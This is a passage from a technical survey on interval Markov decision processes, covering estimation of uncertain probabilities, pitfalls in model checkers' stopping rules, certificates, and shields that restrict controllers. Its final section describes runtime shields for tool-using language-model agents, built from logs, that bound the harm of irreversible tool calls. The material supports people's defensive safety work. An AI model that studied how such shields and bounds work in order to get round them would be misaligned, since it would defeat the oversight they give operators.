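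Without the dynamics, an observation is informative only about nearby points, and the Lipschitz constant determines how nearby. Suppose the constant is L and a run starts at the middle of a region that extends r to either side. With the same noise, a run from elsewhere in the region would end at most L · r away. The modeller can therefore count a landing as certainly inside the target region only if it is at least L · r from the edge, and as possibly inside if it is within L · r of the region. The first count gives the lower limit and the second the upper limit, each with an allowance for sampling error. In the lane example with eight regions, r is 0.125 m. The true constant is 0.5, so the margin is about 6 cm. If the modeller only knows that the constant is at most 2, the margin is 25 cm. No landing in a 25 cm region is then certain to be inside, and every lower limit is zero. (Intervals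 that include zero need different algorithms.)

Smaller regions reduce the margin, but each region needs its own observations. With a fixed amount of data, dividing the regions further eventually makes the bound worse, because the sampling error grows faster than the margin shrinks. This problem is much smaller when the dynamics are known, since every observation can be used for every region. The approach of Nazeri and colleagues needs less prior knowledge, but a Lipschitz constant that is too low makes the bound invalid, and data alone can't establish a safe value for it.

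### Learning while acting

An operator may also want a usable policy before all the data have been collected. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, start with intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999, which exclude almost nothing. They then repeatedly collect runs, update the intervals and compute a robust policy. The operator can stop at any time and use the latest policy.

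Their main method for updating treats an interval as though it came from a certain number of earlier observations, called its strength. If the strength is n, the lower limit is l, and k out of N new cases led to the successor, the new lower limit is

l′ = (n · l + k) / (n + N)

The upper limit changes in the same way, and the strength grows by N. The strength is a range, initially from 5 to 10. The method uses the upper end when the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and the lower end when they don't, so conflicting data have more influence. Intervals can therefore move to values they previously excluded, and can even widen again.

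Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that these intervals don't come with a statistical guarantee. The intervals shrink too fast. Their width falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size, but the sampling error falls only in proportion to 1/√N, so the coverage gets worse as data accumulate. Suppose 10,000 fast steps contain 2,000 faults, and the method processes them in one batch. The interval for the fault probability is then 0.1998 to 0.2008, although the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.004. If the true probability is 0.2, an interval built this way would contain it only about 10% of the time. The intervals converge to the true probability, but at any given time they probably exclude it. They seem suitable for finding a good policy quickly, but not for stating a harm bound.

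The experiments support the first use. Suilen and colleagues compared their method with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on six standard problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and a grid world. Their method was the first to find an optimal policy on all of them. Its performance predictions were usually cautious, while point estimates tended to be too optimistic. The comparison with Hoeffding intervals is harder to judge because the formula in the paper divides the width w, rather than the allowed error, by the number of transitions. With 20 transitions, 1,000 observations and a total error of 0.05, this would give intervals of ±0.002 instead of ±0.058. If the software does the same, those intervals have no valid guarantee either.

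### When the probabilities change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the probabilities stay the same while the data come in. If they change, the guarantee no longer holds, so Suilen and colleagues left the Hoeffding intervals out of their experiments on changing environments. They swapped the probabilities of two actions after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. Only their method found the best policy both before and after the change.

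A cap on the strength, the number of observations that the old data count as, keeps old data from outweighing new data indefinitely. Suppose the machine had 200 faults in its first 1,000 fast steps, and the fault probability then jumps to 0.5. After another 100 steps with 50 faults, an estimate that weights all the data equally is 0.23. If the old data count as at most 50 observations, the estimate is 0.40. A lower cap makes the estimates adapt faster but also makes them less stable when the fault probability is constant.

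An operator who needs a guarantee has to bound how much the probabilities have changed by other means. If there is good reason to think that no probability has changed by more than 0.02 since the data were collected, widening every interval by 0.02 on each side restores the guarantee.

Probabilities that keep varying are harder to estimate. Suppose the fault probability is 0.10 on half the steps and 0.30 on the others, depending on the weather. A long log gives a narrow interval around 0.20, which excludes both actual values. This interval estimates the average probability, but dynamic uncertainty requires one that covers the full range. To find that range, the modeller has to record the weather and estimate the two probabilities separately.

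### When the states leave something out

Counting transitions also assumes that the modeller chose the right states. Suilen and colleagues point out that the Markov property allows a method to break up a run and treat every visit to a state as a separate experiment. If the transition probabilities depend on something that the state doesn't include, the counts mix situations with different probabilities.

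In the machine example, the best guess for the probability of harm during repair is 0.10. Suppose this comes from 200 repairs, 20 of which led to harm. Of these repairs, 150 followed a fault at slow speed and 6 of them led to harm, while 50 followed a fault at fast speed and 14 of them led to harm. The risk is therefore 4% after a fault at slow speed and 28% after a fault at fast speed, but the state F doesn't record the speed at which the fault occurred.

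If the other probabilities are as before, the true probability of harm is 8.0% for "always fast" and 3.9% for "always slow". With more data of the same kind, the bounds approach 3.9% for fast and 4.4% for slow. The bound for fast is then less than half the true value, and comparing the bounds wrongly favours "always fast". Narrower intervals make the error worse, because they exclude the true risk of 28% more firmly. With only 200 observations of each action, the intervals were so wide that the bound for "always fast", 11.7%, happened to exceed the true 8.0%.

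The modeller can fix this by splitting F into two states, one for each kind of fault. If the controller can't tell the faults apart, the modeller can instead keep a single state and give it limits that cover both risks, as for a region of a continuous system. Both fixes require someone to suspect that the kind of fault matters. If the log preserves the order of events, they can then check this easily by sorting the repairs by the action that came before. But many other features of a run could matter, and nobody can detect the influence of unrecorded features from the log.

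## Probabilistic model checkers and numerical soundness

After choosing the states and intervals, a modeller usually computes the bound with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the answer to a question about a model. Several of these programs accept interval MDPs, but their output isn't automatically an upper bound. The standard method approaches the worst-case probability of harm from below, so stopping it early makes the system look safer than it is.

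### From model to answer

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides model checking into three steps. The program expands a compact description of the model into a full table of states and transitions. It then simplifies the table and solves the equations needed to answer the question. On request, it also returns diagnostic information, such as a policy that achieves the computed value.

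The user writes the question as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for describing how a run unfolds. `F "harm"` means the run eventually reaches a state labelled "harm", and `F<=10 "harm"` means it does so within ten steps. The user can ask either for the probability of such an event or whether that probability is below some threshold.

According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of the manual about the modelling language, an interval simply replaces the probability in front of each outcome. The machine example then looks like this:

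```
mdp

module machine
  // 0 = N (normal), 1 = F (faulty), 2 = H (harm), 3 = G (finished)
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [fast]   s=0 -> [0.10,0.30]:(s'=1) + [0.01,0.05]:(s'=2) + [0.65,0.89]:(s'=3);
  [slow]   s=0 -> [0.05,0.10]:(s'=1) + [0.03,0.04]:(s'=2) + [0.86,0.92]:(s'=3);
  [repair] s=1 -> [0.40,0.70]:(s'=0) + [0.05,0.15]:(s'=2) + [0.20,0.50]:(s'=3);
  [end]    s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=2;
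```

Each command names an action and the condition under which it is available, then lists the possible next values of s. The last command keeps a run in H or G once it arrives there.

Larger models often consist of several modules that take steps together. If two such modules both use intervals, PRISM treats them as independent and multiplies the limits. Suppose two parts each fail with probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The interval for "only the first part fails" then runs from 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08 to 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18, and the interval for the second part is the same. The product intervals give an upper bound of 0.35 on the probability that exactly one part fails, which is valid but slightly loose, because no pair of failure probabilities gives more than 0.32.

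### Who minimises and who maximises

An interval MDP query has to specify two choices, the policy's and nature's. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* page on properties puts the policy first, so `Pminmax=? [ F "harm" ]` asks for the policy that minimises harm while nature maximises it. In Storm, `Pmin` or `Pmax` gives only the policy's aim. A separate setting makes nature either "robust", meaning that it works against the policy, or "cooperative". For the machine starting in N, the four combinations give these answers:

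| PRISM | Storm | Meaning | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pminmax | Pmin, robust | safest policy, worst probabilities | 5.9% |
| Pmaxmax | Pmax, cooperative | most harmful policy, worst probabilities | 11.8% |
| Pminmin | Pmin, cooperative | safest policy, best probabilities | 1.6% |
| Pmaxmin | Pmax, robust | most harmful policy, best probabilities | 3.3% |

Only the first two are upper bounds on harm. The word "robust" can mislead here, because someone who wants the most harm any controller could do might well choose `Pmax` and the robust setting. That combination gives 3.3% instead of 11.8%, because it chooses the policy to maximise the probability of harm but the transition probabilities to minimise it. To bound the harm of one particular policy, such as "always fast", the modeller can delete the other commands, and `Pminmax` and `Pmaxmax` then give the same value.

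According to its documentation, Storm by default maximises the probability in models with a choice of actions when a query uses "less than" or "at most". The query "is the probability of harm at most 10%?" therefore checks whether every policy meets the limit. If the answer is "no", some policy may still meet it, as "always slow" does.

Volk and colleagues use a children's board game to show how much the second choice can matter. The players win if they pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair six-sided die, the best strategy wins 63.1% of the time. If each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the best strategy wins 79.6% of the time under the most favorable probabilities and 43.1% under the least favorable.

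In that model, nature can choose a different bias for the die in every state. Storm's *Step Four*, the code that accompanies the tutorial, recommends a parametric model for a die with a single bias that is fixed but unknown. The methods that split a parameter's range into pieces can then be used on that parametric model.

### Current software

PRISM's manual, now at version 4.10.1, covers interval MDPs and interval Markov chains. For both, PRISM can compute the probability that a temporal-logic formula holds and the expected reward collected before reaching a target.

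Storm's support is more recent and still growing. Storm 1.9.0 (2024) introduced interval models and robust value iteration. In 2026, Storm 1.12.0 extended verification to interval Markov chains, and Storm 1.13.0 added queries with a limit on the number of steps. Storm 1.14.0, released that August, mostly concerned other features.

Two more specialised tools are designed for larger interval models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a Julia library that runs value iteration on many processor cores or on a graphics card. States can be updated in parallel because each update in a round depends only on the previous round's values. The library stores only the transitions that can occur and works with PRISM's data formats. On the paper's examples, it used substantially less time and memory than existing tools. IMPaCT, a C++ tool by Ben Wooding and Abolfazl Lavaei,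 builds the interval model itself from the equations of a continuous system, in parallel, and then computes a controller.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl stop value iteration on interval models using a rule that gives no guarantee about the result. Their own prototype has a reliable stopping rule for a broad class of uncertainty sets, including some with curved boundaries. They report that it solves models with a million states in under a minute. It is several orders of magnitude faster than methods that explicitly construct the game between policy and nature.

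### Stopping too early

Probabilistic model checkers commonly stop value iteration when no state's value changes by more than some tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, between iterations, even though the values may still be far from their limit.

For the policy "always slow", the values at N after successive rounds are 0.040, 0.055, 0.0576 and 0.0586, while the true upper harm probability is 0.0588. An operator with a limit of 5.8% who stops after three rounds would accept this policy even though it exceeds the limit. The error is small here because most runs of the machine end within a few steps.

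The error can be much larger than the stopping threshold in a system that waits for a long time. Suppose a system in standby causes harm with probability one in ten million at each step, ends safely with the same probability, and otherwise stays in standby. The true probability of harm is 50%. Value iteration from zero gives 0.0000001 after one round. Because this change is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program stops and reports a harm probability of one in ten million.

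Many programs can instead compare the change with the current value, which is stricter when values are small. In the standby example, this relative rule stops after about 910,000 rounds with an answer of 8.3%. Some programs solve a state's loop to itself directly, which would fix this example, but the same problem arises with loops through several states.

Baier, Klein and colleagues found such errors in real software in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017). On a 41-state model based on an example by Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege, the correct probability was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

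They then used PRISM, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, to check 294 combinations of model and query from a standard benchmark collection. The error was larger than 10⁻⁶ in 67 cases but exceeded 0.001 in only two, both of which were expected numbers of steps in the thousands. The common stopping rule therefore usually works reasonably well, but the output doesn't show when it has failed. In a simplified model of an error handler, which the group had encountered in other work and had not designed to cause errors, ordinary value iteration gave 0.329 and the reliable method gave 0.687. If that had been a probability of harm, the reported figure would have been less than half the true one.

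A bound with a deadline avoids the stopping problem, because the deadline fixes the number of rounds.

### Bracketing the answer

Haddad and Monmege proposed running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. This is called interval iteration. (The interval here is a range for the answer, so the method also applies to models with exact probabilities.) In the run from 1, every state except G starts at 1. For "always slow", the values at N are:

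| Round | From 0 | From 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 14.00% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 12.00% |
| 3 | 5.76% | 6.41% |
| 4 | 5.86% | 6.28% |
| 5 | 5.87% | 5.92% |
| 6 | 5.88% | 5.91% |

The update never lowers a result when one of its inputs rises, so values that start above or below the true ones stay on that side. The true answer therefore always lies between a run started from above and one started from below, and the program can stop once the two are close enough. For a harm bound, the operator should report the upper value. The gap between it and the lower value shows how loose the bound might be.

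Baier and colleagues implemented this method in PRISM for ordinary MDPs and Markov chains and extended it to expected costs. For costs, most increases in the number of rounds were modest, though one was from 5 to 159. For probabilities, the increases were smaller still. The method can be slow when the model takes many steps to reach an outcome. In the standby example, the gap between the two runs shrinks by only two parts in ten million per round, so narrowing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 69 million rounds.

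They also split the model into groups of states that can all reach one another. The program solves these groups one at a time, starting with those nearest the end of a run, so it never updates a state whose successors' values are still far from converged. This often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more.

### Waiting loops

The run from above doesn't always come down. Suppose the operator can also wait in N, which leaves the machine unchanged, and we want the most harm any controller could cause. The update at N now takes the largest of the value of fast, the value of slow and the current value of N. If N starts at 1, waiting has a value of 1, so N stays at 1 forever. The run from below still approaches 11.8%, so the gap between the two runs never closes.

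The worst-case probability of not reaching G is 1, because a controller that always waits never reaches G. That value is far too high as a bound on the probability of harm, because waiting never causes harm.

The program can avoid this problem by removing such loops before it starts. It finds the maximal end components, the largest groups of states in which a run can stay forever under suitable actions, then merges each group into a single state and deletes the actions that stay inside it. In the example, N is such a group by itself, so the program only deletes the waiting action, and the iteration from above then falls to 11.8%. If waiting led to a separate idle state that always returned to N, the program would merge the two. This would not change the answer, because a controller that maximizes the probability of harm can get from either state to the other with certainty, so both must have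 the same value.

When the policy minimises harm, it can stay safe by waiting in a loop like this forever, so the true value of N is 0. The program has to find the states from which the policy can avoid harm with certainty and set their values to 0 before it starts iterating from above.

In some interval models, nature can also create loops by setting the probability of leaving a group of states to zero. If nature maximizes the probability of harm and the policy minimizes it, their best choices about whether and where to leave may differ. The states in a loop can then have different values, and merging them can give a wrong answer.

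### Contraction and exact methods

Bahmani and colleagues handle this problem differently. Their value iteration computes the probability of satisfying a specification, such as finishing safely, that a policy can guarantee whatever nature does. They run it once from below and once from above, and in each round they multiply the upper values by a contraction factor α slightly below 1. A waiting loop can then no longer keep its value at 1, because the value shrinks slightly each round.

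The disadvantage is that the upper run is no longer an upper bound. It approaches a discounted probability, which is lower than the true probability because success counts for less the later it comes. The algorithm stops when the two runs cross and returns the lower run's value. That value is a valid lower bound on the guaranteed probability of success, so one minus it is a valid upper bound on the probability of harm. Applying the same procedure directly to the probability of harm would give a number that is too low.

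The result can be as close to the truth as the user likes if α is close enough to 1. If almost all successes come within 100 steps, α = 0.99995 is enough for a relative error of about 1%. But the user may not know how long success takes. In the standby example, the same α makes the algorithm stop when the probability of success has reached only about 1%, although the true value is 50%. The resulting harm bound of 99% is valid, but too loose to be useful.

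Their exact method, which repeatedly improves nature's choices, needs no contraction factor, but stopping it early is also unsafe. Each improvement raises the probability of harm (from 3.9% to 5.9% in the machine example), so every value before the last may be too low. By contrast, each round of policy iteration with an exact evaluation step gives the full upper harm probability of the current policy.

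| Method | Value after an early stop |
|---|---|
| Value iteration for harm, from 0 | may be too low |
| Value iteration for harm, from 1 | valid upper bound |
| Contraction, applied to success | valid upper bound on harm |
| Improving nature's choices | may be too low |
| Improving the policy, with exact evaluation | valid for the current policy |

Bahmani and colleagues are not quite consistent about the speed of the exact method. In the main text they describe it as sometimes slower than value iteration, but in the appendix they describe it as consistently faster on the drone models.

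### Rounding errors and certificates

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits, and rounding errors can add up over millions of operations. Bahmani and colleagues noticed that rounding could make their exact method cycle. When two successors have almost the same value, a difference in the last digit can change which one nature chooses, and the method then alternates between solutions that are practically equal. They therefore stop the method as soon as the sum of the values no longer falls.

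In an example from Storm's tutorial code, the program analyses a model in which the player can't see the full state and reports a lower bound about 0.0000006 above the upper bound. The tutorial attributes this to the default precision of 10⁻⁶. An error of that size doesn't matter when the limit on the probability of harm is 1%, but it does when the limit is one in a million.

Baier and colleagues do not resolve the problem of rounding errors, but they suggest that programs could track bounds on them. An alternative is to check the final answer separately. An upper harm probability has a simple certificate, a list of numbers that proves the bound without requiring trust in the program that produced it. In this list, H has the number 1, and every other state has a nonnegative number at least as large as the robust update computed from the list.

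This works because value iteration from zero starts with values no higher than the numbers in the list. Each update preserves this relation, so neither the later values nor the true probability can exceed those numbers. The argument also holds when the model has waiting loops.

For "always slow", the candidate upper bounds are 0.059 for N, 0.189 for F and 0 for G. The update gives 0.04 + 0.10 · 0.189 = 0.0589 at N and 0.15 + 0.65 · 0.059 = 0.18835 at F. Each is below the candidate for its state, so 5.9% is a proven upper bound. A short program using exact fractions can do this check in one pass through the model. For the bound to hold for every controller, the check has to cover every action, not only the policy's.

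Values from an iteration stopped early usually fail the test. After four rounds from zero, the values are 0.0586 for N and 0.1874 for F, but the update at N gives 0.0587, which is higher than its current value. Increasing both values by 1% makes them pass here and proves an upper bound of 5.92%, slightly above the true 5.88%. This works because both states can lead directly to harm. In other models, the user may need more rounds or a more careful adjustment.

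The reverse test, which checks that a value is no greater than its update, does not prove a lower bound. With waiting allowed, a value of 1 for N passes this test even though the probability of harm is less than 1.

### Lower limits of zero

The upper bound on the probability of harm can depend heavily on whether the lower limit of a transition probability is exactly zero or slightly above it. Suppose that at each step a system causes harm with a probability between 0 and 0.000001, may move to a permanently safe state, and otherwise stays in its current state. If the probability of moving to the safe state can be zero, the worst case combines that zero with a harm probability of 0.000001 per step, and the upper bound on the probability of eventual harm is 1. If the probability of moving to the safe state is at least 0.001, the upper bound is 0.000001 / 0.001001, or about 0.1%.

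The usual stopping rule can also fail badly on this example. When the safe exit may have probability zero, the first round of value iteration changes the value by exactly 10⁻⁶. A program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ stops there and reports 10⁻⁶, although the correct answer is 1.

Replacing the zero with a tiny positive number satisfies the formal requirements of many algorithms but barely improves the bound. With a lower limit of one in a billion, the upper harm probability is still 99.9%. The modeller needs evidence that the system leaves the state reasonably often. A deadline also helps, because the probability of harm within 1,000 steps is at most 0.1% even if the system never leaves.

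Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if it meets the standard requirement that every possible transition has a lower probability bound above zero, and unstable otherwise. They consider models learned from an agent's experience naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But if a harmful transition is possible and has never been observed, an interval that reflects the data has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero, which makes the model unstable.

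Meggendorfer and colleagues' fast algorithms with a guaranteed stopping rule mostly require the set of possible successors of every action to be certain. For interval models that don't meet this requirement, they offer such an algorithm for maximising an expected total but not for minimising one. Finding the safest policy means minimising expected total harm, so the user has to choose between a fast method without a stopping guarantee and a guaranteed one that builds the whole game. If never finishing counts as a failure, however, the operator can instead maximise the guaranteed probability of reaching G, and the fast algorithm applies.

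### Specifications beyond avoiding harm

An operator may want more than the absence of harm. A typical specification is that a robot eventually stays in its charging area permanently, or that it keeps returning there and never crashes. Model checkers take this specification as a logical formula and translate it into an automaton, a machine that reads a run of the model step by step and accepts it if the formula holds. They then combine the automaton with the model and compute the probability of acceptance.

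For the specification "eventually stays in the charging area for good", some compact automata have to guess the moment after which the robot never leaves, and they reject the run if the guess is wrong. Suppose the robot starts in charging area A, and nature can either keep it there or send it through a corridor to charging area C, where it stays. Every possible run satisfies the specification.

If the probability of leaving A is between 0.1 and 0.9, the model is stable. The robot is certain to leave A eventually, so the automaton can wait until the robot reaches C and then guess correctly. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the model is unstable, and nature can defeat every guessing strategy. Nature keeps the robot in A until the automaton guesses, then sends it into the corridor. If the automaton never guesses, nature never moves the robot. The computed guarantee is therefore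 0%, although the true one is 100%.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that this distinction holds in general. "Good-for-MDPs" automata, which give correct results for ordinary MDPs, also do so for stable interval MDPs. Unstable interval MDPs need "good-for-games" automata, whose nondeterministic choices can be resolved from the past alone, even against an adversary. Deterministic automata always meet this condition because they have no such choices, but they can be exponentially larger.

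Stability also simplifies the calculation. In a stable model, nature can't change which transitions are possible, so the program can use the same method as for an ordinary MDP to find the states where success is certain. Value iteration can then compute the highest guaranteed probability of reaching one of those states.

In an unstable model, this shortcut can give the wrong answer. Consider a robot that has to keep returning to a station, and suppose that nature can send it straight back whenever it sets out. Nature can then prevent the robot from ever reaching a state where success is certain, but it gains nothing by doing so, because a robot that returns to the station forever has satisfied the specification. In an example of this kind by Bahmani and colleagues, the best policy guarantees success with probability 2/3, while the shortcut gives only 1/3.

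## Bounds for learned controllers and AI agents

Model checkers usually compute the safest policy along with its bound, but many controllers are produced by other methods. Some are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Others are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. An operator can either bound the harm that one trained controller would do, or restrict which actions any controller may take and bound the harm of every policy that respects the restriction.

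### Checking one trained policy

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used interval MDPs to analyse neural networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The environment's equations are known and involve no chance, so all the randomness comes from the network. As in the earlier abstractions of continuous systems, the method groups nearby states into regions. The lowest and highest probabilities that the network gives each action within a region become the limits of the intervals in the MDP.

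To find the limits, the method uses the network's internal structure. The network computes a score for each action, and the scores determine the probabilities. Each internal unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) can find the lowest and highest scores in a region. An action's highest probability then combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions. (The paper prints one minus the lowest score there, which looks like a misprint.)

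If two actions have scores between 0 and 1, bounding the scores separately and applying a softmax gives each action a probability between 27% and 73%. But if the two scores are equal throughout the region, the true probability is always 50%. The method therefore keeps splitting regions until every probability range is narrower than a chosen threshold.

For a cruise-control task over seven steps, the bound on the probability of a collision ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the method split them. The tightest bound took two and a half hours to compute. The bound for a pendulum task was 5.7% over six steps, and a bouncing-ball task was completely safe for 20 steps. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most 64 units, and most of these horizons were the longest that the method could handle in three hours.

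Bacci and Parker's earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) dealt with networks that always pick the same action in a given state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks a specific randomised policy derived from an MDP, without building an abstraction of this kind. All of these methods give results for a single policy, so retraining the network means repeating the analysis.

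### From a bound to a shield

A shield is a filter that lets a controller execute only permitted actions. One way to build a shield is to permit every action at first and compute the most harm any controller could do. As long as this bound is above the acceptable limit, we forbid one more action and compute the bound again.

Suppose the limit in the machine example is 10%. With both speeds permitted, the bound is 11.8%. Forbidding fast lowers it to 5.9%, so the shield permits only slow in N and repair in F. The 5.9% bound holds for any controller behind the shield, including a replacement.

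Checking each action separately can permit a controller whose upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 11%. Running fast for one step and slow afterwards has an upper bound of 10.6%, so a shield that checks only one step ahead would permit the fast step. But it would permit fast running again after every repair, and a controller that always runs fast has an upper bound of 11.8%.

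Early probabilistic shields had a similar weakness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) used formal verification to compute the risk of critical decisions, and found that a shielded program needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn tasks such as Pac-Man. But the usual rule compares an action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state, which doesn't limit the total probability of harm over a run, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

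A bound that holds for every controller the shield admits must cover the most harmful one, even if nobody would build it. The shield may therefore forbid actions that the real controller would use sparingly and safely.

### Forbidding as little as possible

The safest policy is a very strict shield, since it permits only one action in each state. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) look for the shield that permits the most state-action pairs while still meeting the limit. This is known as permissive synthesis.

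They start from the inequalities that bound the most harm any controller could do, and add a variable y for each action, which is 1 if the shield permits the action and 0 if not. For running fast, the inequality becomes

x_N ≥ 0.05 + 0.30 · x_F − M · (1 − y)

where M is a large number. If y is 0, the right-hand side is so low that the inequality has no effect. The program maximises the number of permitted actions, subject to the limit on x_N and the requirement that every state keeps at least one action.

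When the worst distributions aren't known in advance, the program can include an inequality for every corner of each uncertainty set, or use linear programming duality as before. On an aircraft collision-avoidance model with 640 states, the corner version had 2.8 million constraints and took 145 seconds, while the dual version had about 60,000 constraints and took 4 seconds. The corner version was faster on models where each action has few possible outcomes.

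The shields for the collision-avoidance models kept 98% to 99% of the available choices, compared with about 26% for a single policy. On an obstacle-navigation problem, they kept 67% to 74%, compared with 24%. Running time didn't depend on model size alone. A vehicle model with only 567 states took 43 minutes with corners and 67 minutes with duality, whereas an obstacle model with 113,000 states took seconds.

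Huynh and colleagues state their guarantee for controllers that always take the same action in the same state. This restriction doesn't matter for a harm bound, because if the inequality holds for every permitted action, it also holds for any random mixture of those actions and for a controller that chooses among them based on the past.

A more practical limitation is that the method counts all actions equally. A shield could keep 98% of them and still forbid one that the task requires. Huynh and colleagues note that a modeller with information about which actions matter could weight them accordingly.

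### Why a list of permitted actions is not enough

Ideally, a shield would block every policy that exceeds the limit and allow every other policy. When the limit is zero, this is possible in a known MDP, because the shield can forbid every action that might eventually lead to harm. Heck and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses an example that we can restate with two rooms. A run enters either room with probability 50%. In each room the controller can take a safe action or one that always causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A controller that causes harm only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that causes harm only in the second. To admit both controllers, the shield has to allow the harmful action in both rooms. But then it also admits a controller that takes the harmful action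 in both rooms and so causes harm with probability 100%. The shield can't distinguish these controllers because it has no information about what they would have done in the other room.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises for known MDPs. An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have behaved safely on every path that the run didn't take. It admits every safe policy, but in the example it also allows harm in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, so it guarantees that the limit is met but permits only the safe action in each room. In their experiments, pessimistic shields were no more permissive than shields designed for a limit of zero.

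A safe shield is "saturated" if admitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, a saturated shield could allow harm in the first room and forbid it in the second, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues build toward such a shield using choices recorded in a log or proposed during operation, adding each one only if the enlarged shield still meets the limit.

During operation, this update has to wait until the end of an episode. Otherwise, an update could permit the harmful action in the first room after a run entered it, and in another run starting from the same shield, an update could permit the action in the second room after that run entered it. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the procedure as a whole would allow harm in every run.

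### Shields with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by making the controller declare how it will spend its permitted risk. The run starts with a budget y equal to the limit on the probability of harm. Whenever the controller chooses an action a, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

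max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

An unsafe state must have a budget of 1. Every other state must have a budget at least as large as the lowest upper harm probability that any policy can achieve from that state, so that the controller always has an acceptable way to continue. If the controller chooses at random among several actions, the left-hand side is the average over those actions, weighted by their probabilities.

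In the machine example with a limit of 11%, a fast step requires 0.05 + 0.30 · v(F) ≤ 0.11, so the controller can assign F a budget of up to 0.20, which is enough because F needs at least 0.188. After a fault, repair requires 0.15 + 0.65 · v(N) ≤ 0.20, which leaves N with at most 0.077. Another fast step would need at least 0.106, so the controller has to run slow or choose fast with a probability of no more than 38%. A fixed list of permitted actions would have to forbid fast from the start.

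In the two-room example, a controller with a budget of 50% could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second. It is then allowed to cause harm in the first room but not in the second. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that see only the past and the proposed action. Here the controller must also state in advance how much risk it would take on paths that may never occur.

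Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that keeps to its budget meets the limit for all probabilities in the uncertainty set. Conversely, every policy that meets the limit can keep to a suitable budget if the minimum budgets are exact. If the minimum budgets are slightly too high, the shield may exclude some safe policies, but the paper bounds the resulting loss of reward.

They tested the method on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man. In place of the true probabilities, the shield used exact binomial intervals computed from up to 20,000 simulated outcomes for each state and action. Shields based on point estimates often exceeded the limit when the samples were small or moderate. The robust shields kept to the limit but earned less reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet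 the limit.

These experiments support the theory only weakly, because each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, the probability of harm could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The proof is much stronger evidence for the guarantee.

### Certifying AI agents from their logs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran their experiments with a simulator that could produce as many outcomes as they wanted for any state and action, but the operators of many systems have only records of past runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields for controllers that learn from such records. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build shields from the logs of AI agents.

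The agents are language models that receive a goal in ordinary language and pursue it through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. Some calls, such as those that delete a database or send a payment, can't be undone. Baheri and Wei treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software as the system it controls.

The model's state is the whole transcript of the task, which can grow without limit. The shield replaces it with a few yes/no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or has already made an irreversible call. Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call, plus a HALT action that ends the task and hands control to a person. The shield lists the actions permitted in each state, which always include HALT.

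The transition probabilities come from the logs, but the agent chooses its calls based on what has happened so far, which can bias the estimates. Suppose a call fails half the time and the agent repeats it until it succeeds. The share of failures within each run would then average only 31% across runs.

Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing a sample budget for every state and action before anyone looks at the logs. Each estimate uses exactly that many outcomes, taken from the start of the log. They put an L1 ball around each estimate, with its size set by Weissman's inequality. If the log contains too few outcomes for some state and action, the uncertainty set becomes every distribution over the possible outcomes. Missing data can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it. For logs that someone has already examined, they recommend a confidence sequence or a separate dataset.

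Robust value iteration then gives an upper bound on the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps, assuming the most harmful actions the shield allows and the most harmful transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. At the chosen confidence level, such as 95%, the bound holds for every controller behind the shield, so a different language model can take over without a new calculation. Baheri and Wei can use the same logs to build the uncertainty set and to choose the shield, as with other uncertainty sets built from data.

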